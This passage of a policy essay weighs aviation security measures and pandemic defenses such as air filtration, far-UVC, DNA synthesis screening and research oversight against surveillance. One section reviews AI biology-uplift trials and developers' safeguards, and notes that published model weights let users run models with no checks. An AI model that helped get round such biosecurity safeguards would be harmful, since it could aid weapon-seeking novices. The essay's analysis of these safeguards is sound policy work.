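| One a year | $80,000 | $18 million |
| One every 10 years | $800,000 | $180 million |
| One every 100 years | $8 million | $1.8 billion |
| One every 200 years | $16 million | $3.6 billion |

The cockpit doors pass the regulators' test if such attacks happen at least about once every 125 years, but the air marshals fail it even if one happens every year.

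The equal division of risk rests on judgment, not data, and the ranking could change if that division were badly wrong. But even if marshals stopped every hijacking on the flights they took and nothing else worked, they would still cost $30 million per life saved. The door would cost more per life saved only if it removed less than half a percent of the risk.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated how high the rate of attacks must be for a security measure to pay for itself, rather than guessing the rate. They valued the loss from one successful attack at $50 billion. Marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would pay for themselves only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. Stewart and Mueller suggested cutting the marshals' budget by 75 percent and doubling the budget for training pilots to carry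 guns, which costs about $15 per flight, compared with $3,300 for a marshal.

### What screening does that a door cannot

Cockpit doors do not protect against bombs. Stewart and Mueller's first study excluded bombs, so its low figure for doors does not justify closing airport checkpoints. Screening can deter both hijackers and bombers, and it can find a weapon before anyone is in danger. Fortune (2026) describes how the United States added layers of screening over time, often in response to particular attacks, including bombs hidden in luggage.

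People kept trying to bomb airliners after reinforced cockpit doors were in place. In 2006 British police used investigation and monitoring to catch a group planning to destroy several airliners with liquid explosives, a plot that cockpit doors could not have stopped. In 2009 a man on a flight to Detroit failed to detonate explosives in his underwear, and passengers and crew overpowered him. In a 2018 analysis of bombs on airliners, Stewart and Mueller found that police work and explosives-sniffing dogs were worth their cost. They again found that air marshals were not, and neither were officers who watch travelers for suspicious behavior.

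X-ray machines and dogs are used to find explosives, and they work equally well whoever owns the bag. They are intrusive, since everybody must submit to a search, but unlike a watchlist, they don't require a file on anybody.

### Watchlists and passenger pre-screening

The US government was already pre-screening passengers in 2001 with a computer program called CAPPS, which selected some for extra attention based partly on how they had booked their travel. On September 11 it selected about half of the hijackers. Because CAPPS was designed to guard against bombs in luggage, the airlines only held the selected passengers' checked bags until those passengers had boarded, which did not stop the attack.

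On the morning of September 11, 2001, the US government's list of people barred from flying had fewer than 20 names. By 2016 the No Fly List had about 81,000, fewer than 1,000 of them US citizens or permanent residents. Under Secure Flight, which began in 2009, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over name checks from the airlines. Every passenger now gives a full name, date of birth and sex, and the agency compares these details with its watchlists before the airline can issue a boarding pass.

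Mistakes on the No Fly List have been hard to correct. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the list by filling in a form incorrectly. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, and she did not win a court order requiring the government to correct its records until 2014. Another federal judge ruled the same year that the procedure for challenging a listing was unconstitutional.

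Hardened cockpit doors should have weakened the case for watchlists, at least against hijackers. In Stewart and Mueller's 2013 model, each of eleven checks before boarding, including the watchlist, has a 10 percent chance of stopping a hijacker, and the door has a 75 percent chance. With all the ordinary layers in place, a hijacker succeeds 6.6 percent of the time. Removing the watchlist raises that by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3 points if there were no door. The door therefore cuts the watchlist's value against hijackers to a quarter of what it was, if the layers fail independently, which Stewart and Mueller admit may not hold. The door does not change the watchlist's value against bombers.

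No government appears to have shortened a watchlist or dropped passenger checks because of the doors. The advisory committee's 2025 report still lists checking passenger lists against databases as a layer of security alongside them. The United States did cut back, but for other reasons. In 2004 it abandoned CAPPS II, a plan to score passengers using commercial data, after objections about privacy. In 2025 it ended Quiet Skies, which had sent air marshals, hired to guard the cockpit, to observe travelers who were not on any watchlist. It cited the program's cost and alleged political misuse.

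Australia offers the closest example of a country reducing other security because of the doors. Stewart and Mueller quote a 2005 press report that, after better screening and bulletproof doors were introduced, little intelligence pointed to particular flights at risk, so Australian air marshals flew at random or protected important passengers. A newspaper reported in 2008 that Australia had cut its marshal force by a third. The doors may have contributed to that cut, but it did not reduce the monitoring of passengers.

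One reason for keeping the lists is that the public still won't accept the harm that remains possible with the cockpit door in place. In the interception formula, capping deaths at a few hundred removes the need to stop people in advance only if a society will tolerate losing an airliner now and then. Budgets and institutions also help explain why surveillance outlasts its original justification, and a later section covers them.

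### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The crew could open the door with an emergency keypad code if a pilot had collapsed, but a person inside could override the code so that a hijacker couldn't get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal it. The captain pounded on the door for several minutes before the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

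The 2015 Germanwings crash was probably the second in which a pilot locked a colleague out of the cockpit. In November 2013 a Mozambican airliner crashed in Namibia with 33 people on board, and investigators concluded that the captain had apparently locked out his first officer. The danger was foreseeable, because Stewart and Mueller had warned that the door could protect attackers who got into the cockpit. They were thinking of hijackers who slipped in while the door was open rather than a pilot.

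These 183 deaths count against the doors. Spread over the years since 2003, they come to about eight a year worldwide. Under Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, the doors save 50 lives a year in the United States alone. If a repeat of September 11 would happen only once a century, they save five a year, and the benefit is no longer obvious. The comparison is rough, because an unlocked door doesn't guarantee a rescue. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir flight 990 got back into the cockpit but could not save the plane from what American investigators judged to be his co-pilot's deliberate dive, a finding that Egypt disputes.

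Within three days of the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines guard against a dangerous insider by keeping at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left, as was already the practice in the United States. Many airlines adopted the rule immediately. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule. The airline argued that it did not improve safety and that opening the door more often and for longer weakened the defense against outsiders.

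Regulators kept the cockpit lock and focused on pilots instead. Lubitz had a history of depression, and doctors had recently declared him unfit to work, but he hid this from his employer. French investigators recommended clearer rules on when a doctor may break confidentiality to protect the public. European rules that took effect in 2021 require a psychological assessment before an airline hires a pilot, support programs where pilots can seek help from colleagues, and random alcohol tests. These measures are a form of monitoring, but they apply to a small profession that people choose to enter. Pilots who fear losing their licenses have a reason to hide an illness, as do people who fear quarantine.

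### Secondary barriers

The cockpit door also has to open in flight, when pilots need the toilet, a meal or a relief pilot. A technical committee found in 2011 that trained attackers could rush the cockpit within seconds, and that blocking the aisle with a drinks cart or a crew member did not work well enough. A secondary barrier is a light, retractable gate between the cabin and the cockpit door. Crews close it before they unlock the door, and it must hold an attacker back for at least five seconds, long enough to shut the door again.

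United Airlines began installing secondary cockpit barriers in 2004. By 2023 airlines had removed most of the barriers in service, and the FAA didn't know why. Congress ordered the agency in 2018 to require them on new aircraft.

The agency estimates that the rule pays for itself if there is at least a 0.66 percent chance of an attack each year. It divided $236.5 million by the $35.7 billion that averting one attack would save. But $236.5 million is the present value of 49 years of costs, and using the annual cost of $20.3 million gives about 0.06 percent, or one attack in roughly 1,800 years. The calculation also assumes that the barrier stops every attack and that no other layer of security would have done so. If the barrier removes only 5 percent of the risk, as Stewart and Mueller estimated in 2013, the threshold rises to about 1.1 percent a year.

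The 2023 cockpit barrier rule covers passenger aircraft built for US airlines after August 25, 2025. The FAA then allowed an extra year because airlines said that manufacturers were only just getting the barriers certified and crews still needed training, as FlightGlobal's *Horizon Air seeks more time to comply with cockpit barrier rule* explains. Most exemptions ended on July 31, 2026, according to Infobae's *La segunda barrera que nació del 11-S* (2026), while Airways says the requirement took effect on August 25. The FAA has refused a further exemption for the Embraer 170 and 175 regional jets. AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay* reports that JetBlue asked for another year for its Airbus A220s because the barrier for that model was late.

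Few planes have the barrier so far. In June 2026, Southwest had it on about 45 planes and American on more than 30, out of about 5,900 in the national passenger fleet. The rule doesn't cover cargo planes or foreign airlines, and a hijacker, like a car thief, can choose an unprotected target. Airlines could take 25 to 28 years to replace their older aircraft, about as long as the Dutch needed to replace their cars.

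In 2024 Congress told the FAA to require barriers on existing passenger aircraft too. The advisory committee reported in August 2025 without reaching consensus. Its technical group wanted to give airlines eight years to comply and to limit the requirement by flight length. Its economic group found that barriers on regional aircraft would not be worth their cost. The pilots' union wants every airliner covered. By late August 2026 the FAA had issued no rule for existing aircraft. If it issues one in 2027 and accepts the eight-year period, some airliners could fly without a barrier until 2035.

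## Pandemic defenses and the policing of biology

A locked cockpit door stops even a hijacker nobody suspected. The equivalent for a pandemic would be buildings, masks and vaccines that keep a new virus from spreading, whether someone released it or it arose naturally. If these defenses worked well enough, governments might no longer need to check who orders synthetic DNA, which experiments laboratories run or what people ask AI models about viruses. No country has such defenses yet. Some of the parts exist, but two of them gave disappointing results when researchers tested them in real buildings.

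### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on preventing the misuse of biology, wrote the fullest plan for these defenses, and he also wants more policing. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic single-handedly. He thought nobody could at the time, because scientists had not credibly identified a virus that would cause a new pandemic. He wants governments to delay the point when individuals can start one, build systems that detect any new pathogen early, and install defenses that block nearly all infections.

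Esvelt sorts possible attackers by whether threats can deter them. Powerful states gain nothing from a weapon that would also infect their own people, and rogue states and most extremists want to coerce others, so retaliation or exposure can influence them. "Zealots" want the deaths for their own sake. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual," and Esvelt thinks only convincing proof that every available attack would fail could deter them. Until such proof exists, the only protection is to prevent them from getting the means to attack.

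Delay works by keeping the number of capable people small. Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the relevant laboratory skills in 2022. If one person in a million is willing, as Bostrom guesses, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.03. If 30 million people had the skills, it would be 30. This assumes that willingness and skill are unrelated, which is too optimistic, because a willing person can study for the relevant degree, and Aum Shinrikyo had a graduate-trained virologist.

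Most of Esvelt's delaying measures apply to institutions. He proposes a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, liability for research that leads to a catastrophe, and screening of all orders for synthetic DNA. He also wants intelligence agencies to monitor extremists whose beliefs might lead them to welcome mass death, and their links to people with the relevant technical skills. His examples include the belief that there is too much suffering for anyone to be born, and despair over a disappearing culture. Hardly anyone who holds such views is dangerous, so this is preventive surveillance based on people's opinions. But Esvelt proposes it only until there are reliable ways to detect and contain a pandemic.

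Esvelt doubts that adequate defenses will protect all of humanity even in the medium term, and a country with good defenses would still share the world with countries that have none.

### Cleaning the air

An infected person breathes out tiny particles that carry virus, and in a stuffy room the particles build up. Ventilation dilutes them and filters remove them. If the air mixes well, then

virus in the air = rate at which people breathe it out ÷ rate at which the room loses it

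Engineers measure how fast a room loses airborne virus in air changes per hour, the number of times an hour that clean air replaces the room's volume. Raising a room from 1.5 to 5 air changes an hour cuts the virus in its air by 70 percent, because 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also recommends 5.

Cleaning the air reduces infection when air is the only route of transmission. At a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to cages of guinea pigs. With the ward's ultraviolet lamps off, 35 percent of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5 percent with the lamps on.

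People in a building also talk face to face, share meals and touch the same door handles. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in 91 English care homes, about half of which received portable filters for communal rooms and some bedrooms. Residents with a filter in their bedroom averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for similar residents in the other homes. After adjustment, the rate was 8 percent lower, with an uncertainty range from 36 percent lower to 33 percent higher. This makes a halving of infections very unlikely, but a worthwhile cut of a quarter remains possible.

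In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, air scientists Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech blame the equipment for the result. Each calculates that the filters supplied only one or two air changes an hour, and both suspect that many filters were off. Marr points to a sentence about low adherence in the paper by Hay and colleagues, but they list it among possible explanations for the result and respond by citing staff reports that the filters were usually running. They also report that the typical bedroom filter was in use on 97 percent of days, though it may not have run all day.

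The objection that the purifiers were too small is stronger, but it doesn't fully explain the result. In a room with 1.5 air changes an hour, adding one or two should cut the virus in the air by 40 to 57 percent. Infections fell by much less, so much of the spread in these homes was probably by touch or at close range, where a filter across the room does little. Hay and colleagues also consider that possibility. They doubt that care homes would have accepted larger units, which are noisier and make rooms colder. One resident kept turning off the nearest purifier because he disliked wasting electricity.

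Hay and colleagues estimate that filters would cost about £10,275 per care home over five years, or £154 million for all care homes in England. At that price, even a modest benefit in a severe pandemic could justify buying them.

### Far-ultraviolet light

Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps kill microbes but also burn skin and eyes, so installers point them at the ceiling and rely on air currents to carry microbes up to the light. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested such lamps in homes for older people in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*. According to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025), there were 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference too small to show a benefit. A further analysis pooled all the cycles and found 0.32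 fewer infections a week. Two members of the team, Shoubridge and Rogers, emphasize this favorable figure in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026). Because the researchers added that analysis after the main one failed, it is a reason to run another trial but weak evidence that the lamps work.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometers. The outer layer of skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells, so lamps could shine directly on people in a room. Esvelt calculates that at the exposure limit set by one American standards body, far-UVC would destroy over 99 percent of the pathogens in fine airborne particles within five minutes, but only about 5 percent of those in droplets that take a second to pass between two people talking. He suggests lamps that brighten when somebody speaks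 or coughs, but nobody has established that the doses involved are safe in the long term.

Laboratory results for far-UVC are good, but researchers have little evidence from occupied buildings. Veeva's *Far-UVC light devices in long-term care facilities to reduce infections*, a trial registration, cites tests in which a permitted dose inactivated 90 percent of an airborne human coronavirus in about eight minutes. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, describes a randomized trial testing whether the lamps reduce illness in care homes. PreMiEr's *International Trial to Test Far-UVC Light as a Hospital Disinfection Tool* announces another, in two Bolivian hospitals, with identical dummy lamps for comparison. That trial targets drug-resistant bacteria around hospital sinks, so even a clear success would provide little evidence about pandemic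 viruses.

Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lamps because infectious disease costs the US economy about $2,000 per worker a year. At the prices he gives for 2022, lighting 100 square meters cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If ten people work in that space, their illnesses cost about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of that loss to cover their cost. Widespread use probably depends on much cheaper light sources. Esvelt's preferred option, light-emitting diodes, would have to become at least 50 times more efficient.

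### Respirators for the people who keep things running

A respirator protects its wearer regardless of where the virus came from. Reusable models have a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters. One can last for years, so a stockpile needs one per worker instead of hundreds of disposable masks. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the contaminants its wearer inhales tenfold. Powered models, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood, protect better.

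Esvelt wants still better equipment, comfortable and reliable enough that an untrained person would wear it to work during a pandemic that kills most of those it infects. He thinks this requires no fundamental advance, but in 2022 nobody had developed it at a reasonable cost. He estimates that food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing employ about a tenth of Americans. He says equipping a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. If he means per person equipped, the total is under $15 billion for about 49 million Americans.

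This stockpile would not by itself stop an outbreak, because most people would have no respirator. It would let workers who have respirators keep the water running and the shops supplied while everyone else stayed at home. Even if the virus kept spreading, this could prevent additional deaths from hunger and disorder.

### Vaccines in 100 days

The first fully tested Covid vaccine was authorized 326 days after the virus's genome was published. In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The method is to prepare for whole families of viruses, so that scientists only have to adapt a vaccine they have already partly tested.

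The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds much of this work, calls the 100 Days Mission "an operationally achievable reality in the not-too-distant future" (CEPI 2026). The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress, is less optimistic. Its *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, from January 2026, judges the target not yet achievable in many areas. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026) finds that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and that most candidate products have stalled at Phase 1, the first small trials in people.

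The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested pandemic defenses at a time when there was no approved vaccine and only limited laboratory data on candidates. CEPI's *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) puts the delay between the estimated first case and the first report to the World Health Organization at under two weeks, compared with three months for the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 and one month for Covid. It also compares how soon the first volunteer received a trial dose. These are real gains, but a first trial dose comes well before mass vaccination.

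Even a vaccine that met the target might arrive too late. Esvelt notes that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of Covid, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. He adds that a competent attacker could choose or alter a virus to evade publicly known vaccines and drugs. He still wants vaccine factories built but doesn't want to rely on them.

### Combining the layers

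An invented outbreak shows how the layers combine. Each case infects five others, and 80 percent of transmission happens in shared indoor spaces. So each case infects four people there and one elsewhere, mostly at home. Cleaning the shared air prevents 70 percent of the transmission there, leaving

4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2

If people also wear masks that cut all the remaining transmission by 60 percent, the figure falls to 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Each case then infects fewer than one other person, and the outbreak shrinks. But few people wear a mask at dinner or in bed. If masks work only in shared spaces, the figure is

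1.2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.48

and the outbreak grows. Even perfectly clean shared spaces would leave one new infection per case, so no improvement in offices, schools and trains could end this outbreak without some protection at home.

Defenses that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it enough for a vaccine to help. The table assumes 100 initial cases and a new round of infections every five days, or 20 rounds in 100 days. It ignores immunity among people who have recovered.

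| Defenses | People infected per case | New cases in the 20th round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | More people than exist |
| Clean air in shared spaces | 2.2 | About 700 million |
| Clean air, masks in shared spaces only | 1.48 | About 250,000 |
| Clean air, masks everywhere | 0.88 | About 8 |
| Air cleaning that prevents only 8%, masks everywhere | 1.87 | About 28 million |

With clean air alone, a vaccine that took 100 days would come after most of the damage, but adding masks in shared spaces would keep the outbreak small enough to contain until the vaccine arrived. The last row uses the 8 percent difference from the care-home trial instead of the hoped-for 70 percent. Care homes are an unusually hard setting because staff have to wash and feed residents, but nobody has yet shown a 70 percent reduction in an ordinary office or school.

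The simple sum overstates the effect of transmission at home, because a virus soon runs out of people to infect there and can reach a new household only through a shared space. If each case infects 0.48 people in shared spaces and an infected household has two cases on average, each household infects 0.96 others and the outbreak slowly dies out. With 2.5 cases per household, the figure is 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Moving patients out of the home early, as Leicester did with smallpox, would reduce cases per household but also bring back some of the coercion that the defenses were supposed to replace.

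A more contagious virus would also spread despite these defenses. Clean air and masks everywhere cut transmission by about 82 percent, which is enough to keep an outbreak from growing only if each case would otherwise infect fewer than about 5.7 people. A person with measles typically infects 12 or more others in a population with no immunity.

### What these defenses miss

Clean air does not protect against diseases that spread by other routes. Bundibugyo virus spreads through contact with body fluids, so gloves, gowns and safe burials matter more than filters. Insects, food and water carry other diseases, and each needs its own defense, such as mosquito control or water treatment.

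Slow or silent infections are dangerous because people don't put on masks until something alarms them. HIV spread for years before doctors noticed it, and Esvelt gives its death toll as 36 million. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect much of the world before anybody opened a stockpile. Filters and lamps would still work because they don't depend on an alarm, which is the best argument for installing them permanently. Without them, the only remedy is early detection, which requires systems that look for unfamiliar pathogens.

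Attacks on crops and livestock bypass the defenses that protect people. Governments respond to animal diseases mainly by restricting movement and killing animals. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, which began by accident, the British government slaughtered more than six million animals. Vaccines existed, but using them would have delayed the country's return to meat export markets. Governments could limit the damage from a deliberate attack without surveillance by providing resistant crop varieties, a wider mix of crops and food reserves.

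### Mirror bacteria

The most serious gap in the defenses concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution cannot reverse every molecule at once, so only a laboratory could make such a bacterium.

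In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt, warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins fail to trigger some immune responses. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might not be able to digest them. The bacteria could therefore spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Several of the scientists had wanted to build mirror bacteria and were at first skeptical of the danger.

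Adamala and colleagues considered defending against mirror bacteria with mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror viruses that attack the bacteria. They think these could protect some people and places, but not the whole living world before the bacteria spread and evolved. According to a National Academies slide presentation, medicines may likewise be possible, but there is no plausible way for them to protect plants, animals and ecosystems. Under the interception formula, damage has no cap, so governments must stop close to 100 percent of attempts.

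The danger of mirror bacteria is uncertain because nobody has observed one. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for such a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. If the advisers are right, the worst case is less likely, but nobody could safely test this by building one.

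Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria doesn't require watching everyone, because making one would be far harder than any biological engineering so far. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away. They recommend a ban on trying to create mirror bacteria and on making two key precursors, a complete mirror genome and a complete set of mirror proteins. They would also consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They want no new restrictions on smaller mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs. These controls would affect a few specialized laboratories and suppliers, whereas the ingredients in Bostrom's easy-nukes thought experiment were in every home.

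For mirror life, a ban has to come before defenses. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that one successful experiment might make containment and defense impossible, with few reliable warning signs beforehand. They treat countermeasures as a limited backup. Because the science is spread across many countries, they advise the United States to avoid secrecy, work with China, and promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects others of trying. Scientists widely agree that it shouldn't be created, but their agreement is not binding. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a synthetic biologist who says nearly everyone opposes creating it, but reports that preventing it is proving difficult.

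### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders of open science accept DNA synthesis screening more readily than other controls. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with known hazards and check that customers have a legitimate use for anything dangerous. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In 2022, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily supplied about 80 percent of the market, so a determined attacker would look for a company outside it.

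Screening can also protect customers' privacy. Esvelt helped found SecureDNA, a system that checks encrypted DNA orders without revealing their contents to the people who run it. It can also look for hazards that scientists have reported confidentially, so nobody has to publish a warning that could help someone make them.

US screening rules remain unsettled. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how voluntary guidance in 2010 became a condition of federal research funding, which an executive order overturned in May 2025. The government still promises a replacement on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from October 13, 2026 companies must catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble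 a listed hazard. By October 2 the government had not issued guidance explaining how.

Several bills in Congress would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company selling to US customers to screen orders, and would have testers try to get past the checks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who advocate screening, cite a British analysis in *Competitive Compliance* that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on a guess about how often people would attempt an attack.

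Better pandemic defenses would weaken the case for screening only a little. Screening costs little, affects few people and also covers threats to crops, which masks and filters can't protect. It could be lighter for sequences whose only danger is a respiratory outbreak that the defenses have been shown to contain. Monitoring extremists for their beliefs is much more intrusive, and Esvelt justifies it by the lack of defenses, so it should be the first control to end.

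### Licenses and research oversight

Governments also license the people and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The United States does this through its Select Agent Program, which includes federal background checks. Licensing is narrow and fairly cheap, but it depends on the people who pass being trustworthy. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with authorized access sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though a scientific panel later said the laboratory evidence alone did not prove it. Good air filtration would help little against a letter containing anthrax, so licensing would stay in place.

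Research oversight imposes the greatest burdens. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, ends federal funding for research it classes as dangerous gain-of-function, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new and more harmful properties. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

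*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new US policy applies to research based on its possible consequences, whereas earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the policy, describes an independent review board and penalties that include a five-year ban on new federal life-science grants. Privately funded research stays outside the policy unless Congress passes a law.

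The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) describes concern that the restrictions, due to take effect in mid-November, will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

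The best argument for relaxing controls is that vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests come from research on pathogens, so a badly drawn ban can slow the defenses that would make it unnecessary. The best argument for keeping some controls is that a few experiments create dangers that no defense can yet contain, and stopping them does little harm. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) suggests a partial solution by defining objective criteria that let reviewers tell those experiments from ordinary work on tuberculosis. As respiratory defenses improve, reviewers could raise the level of risk at which they intervene, while leaving mirror organisms under a complete ban.

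### AI models and novices

AI could give unskilled people expert advice and so undo much of what delay achieves. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio tested models on practical virology problems, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took questions in their own specialties. But a model that answers questions well may not help a novice do experiments. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks chosen to stand in for more dangerous work. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

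The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled estimate put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since, so its results are reassuring about the models of that time but a poor guide to current ones.

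AI developers have set thresholds for how much a model can help people make weapons before it needs stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In its test, people who used the model scored 63 percent on a written plan, while those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Two months later OpenAI applied its "High" biology safeguards to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Its next threshold, "Critical", covers help in creating new kinds of threat. A written plan is much easier to improve than laboratory skill, which may explain why the companies were more worried than the trial results suggest.

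The safeguards include software that checks users' conversations for dangerous biology and blocks some answers. This is a narrow form of preventive surveillance, because the software examines everyone's messages to stop a few people. The US policy on risky research sets up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology but doesn't ban the use of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

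If defenses against respiratory outbreaks were proven, developers could let their AI models answer more questions about ordinary virology, and verified researchers should have wider access even now. Developers should keep blocking questions that bear on building mirror organisms. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Once somebody publishes the parameters of an equally capable model, users can run it without any checks, leaving only the controls on materials and laboratories.

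## Detecting disease without tracking people

Masks, vaccines and isolation depend on an alarm that an outbreak has begun. In the invented outbreak above, new cases multiply fivefold every five days without defenses, so an alarm ten days earlier would come when there were one twenty-fifth as many new cases.

Smallpox surveillance meant finding patients, but a laboratory can detect a virus in a city's sewage without learning who has it. Sewage testing becomes surveillance of people when officials can tie a result to a list of names short enough to act on. Bostrom wants surveillance to stop attackers in advance, which sewage testing can't do. It helps only after a pathogen is spreading, and only if there are defenses to deploy.

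### Sewage, aircraft and air

Many viruses pass into the feces or saliva of the people they infect, sometimes before those people feel ill, so testing sewage can provide a warning. Workers at a treatment plant sample the incoming sewage. A laboratory concentrates the genetic material and runs a PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of a virus's genes until there is enough to measure. The laboratory may also sequence the material, reading the genes letter by letter to identify the variant. Analysts compare the results with those from earlier weeks, and health officials decide whether to alert hospitals or look for patients.

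Sewage monitoring gives more warning when other ways of detecting a disease are slower. In New Haven in the spring of 2020, Yale researchers found that coronavirus levels in sewage sludge ran at most two days ahead of positive tests when they dated each test by the day of the swab, and six to eight days ahead when they used the day officials reported the result. Most of the advantage came from delays in reporting tests. Sewage could give more warning of a disease that doctors weren't testing for, as long as the laboratory was checking the sewage for it.

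A PCR test detects only genetic material that closely matches the sequence its designers chose. In February 2026, Wisconsin recorded two unrelated measles cases. Sewage testing caught one before anyone reported it and missed the other, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*. The test missed the second case because it failed to detect that genotype, which caused about 5 to 10 percent of American measles cases in 2025. Officials have since released a modified procedure that detects it better. This gap arose by chance, but an attacker who knew which tests laboratories used could deliberately look for a similar one.

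Health agencies can look for infections arriving from abroad by testing toilet waste from planes. Euronews' *How aeroplane wastewater could help spot the next pandemic* (2026) describes a project in which American and British agencies collected 424 samples from flights between the two countries from March 2024 to January 2025. According to a summary of that report by the Moldovan news site Point, the researchers found XEC, a new Covid variant, on flights from Britain on September 17, 2024, four weeks before they found it on flights from the United States. Doctors had recorded the first American case in July, so the samples did not catch the variant's arrival, but they did give about a month's notice before it began to spread widely in the United States.

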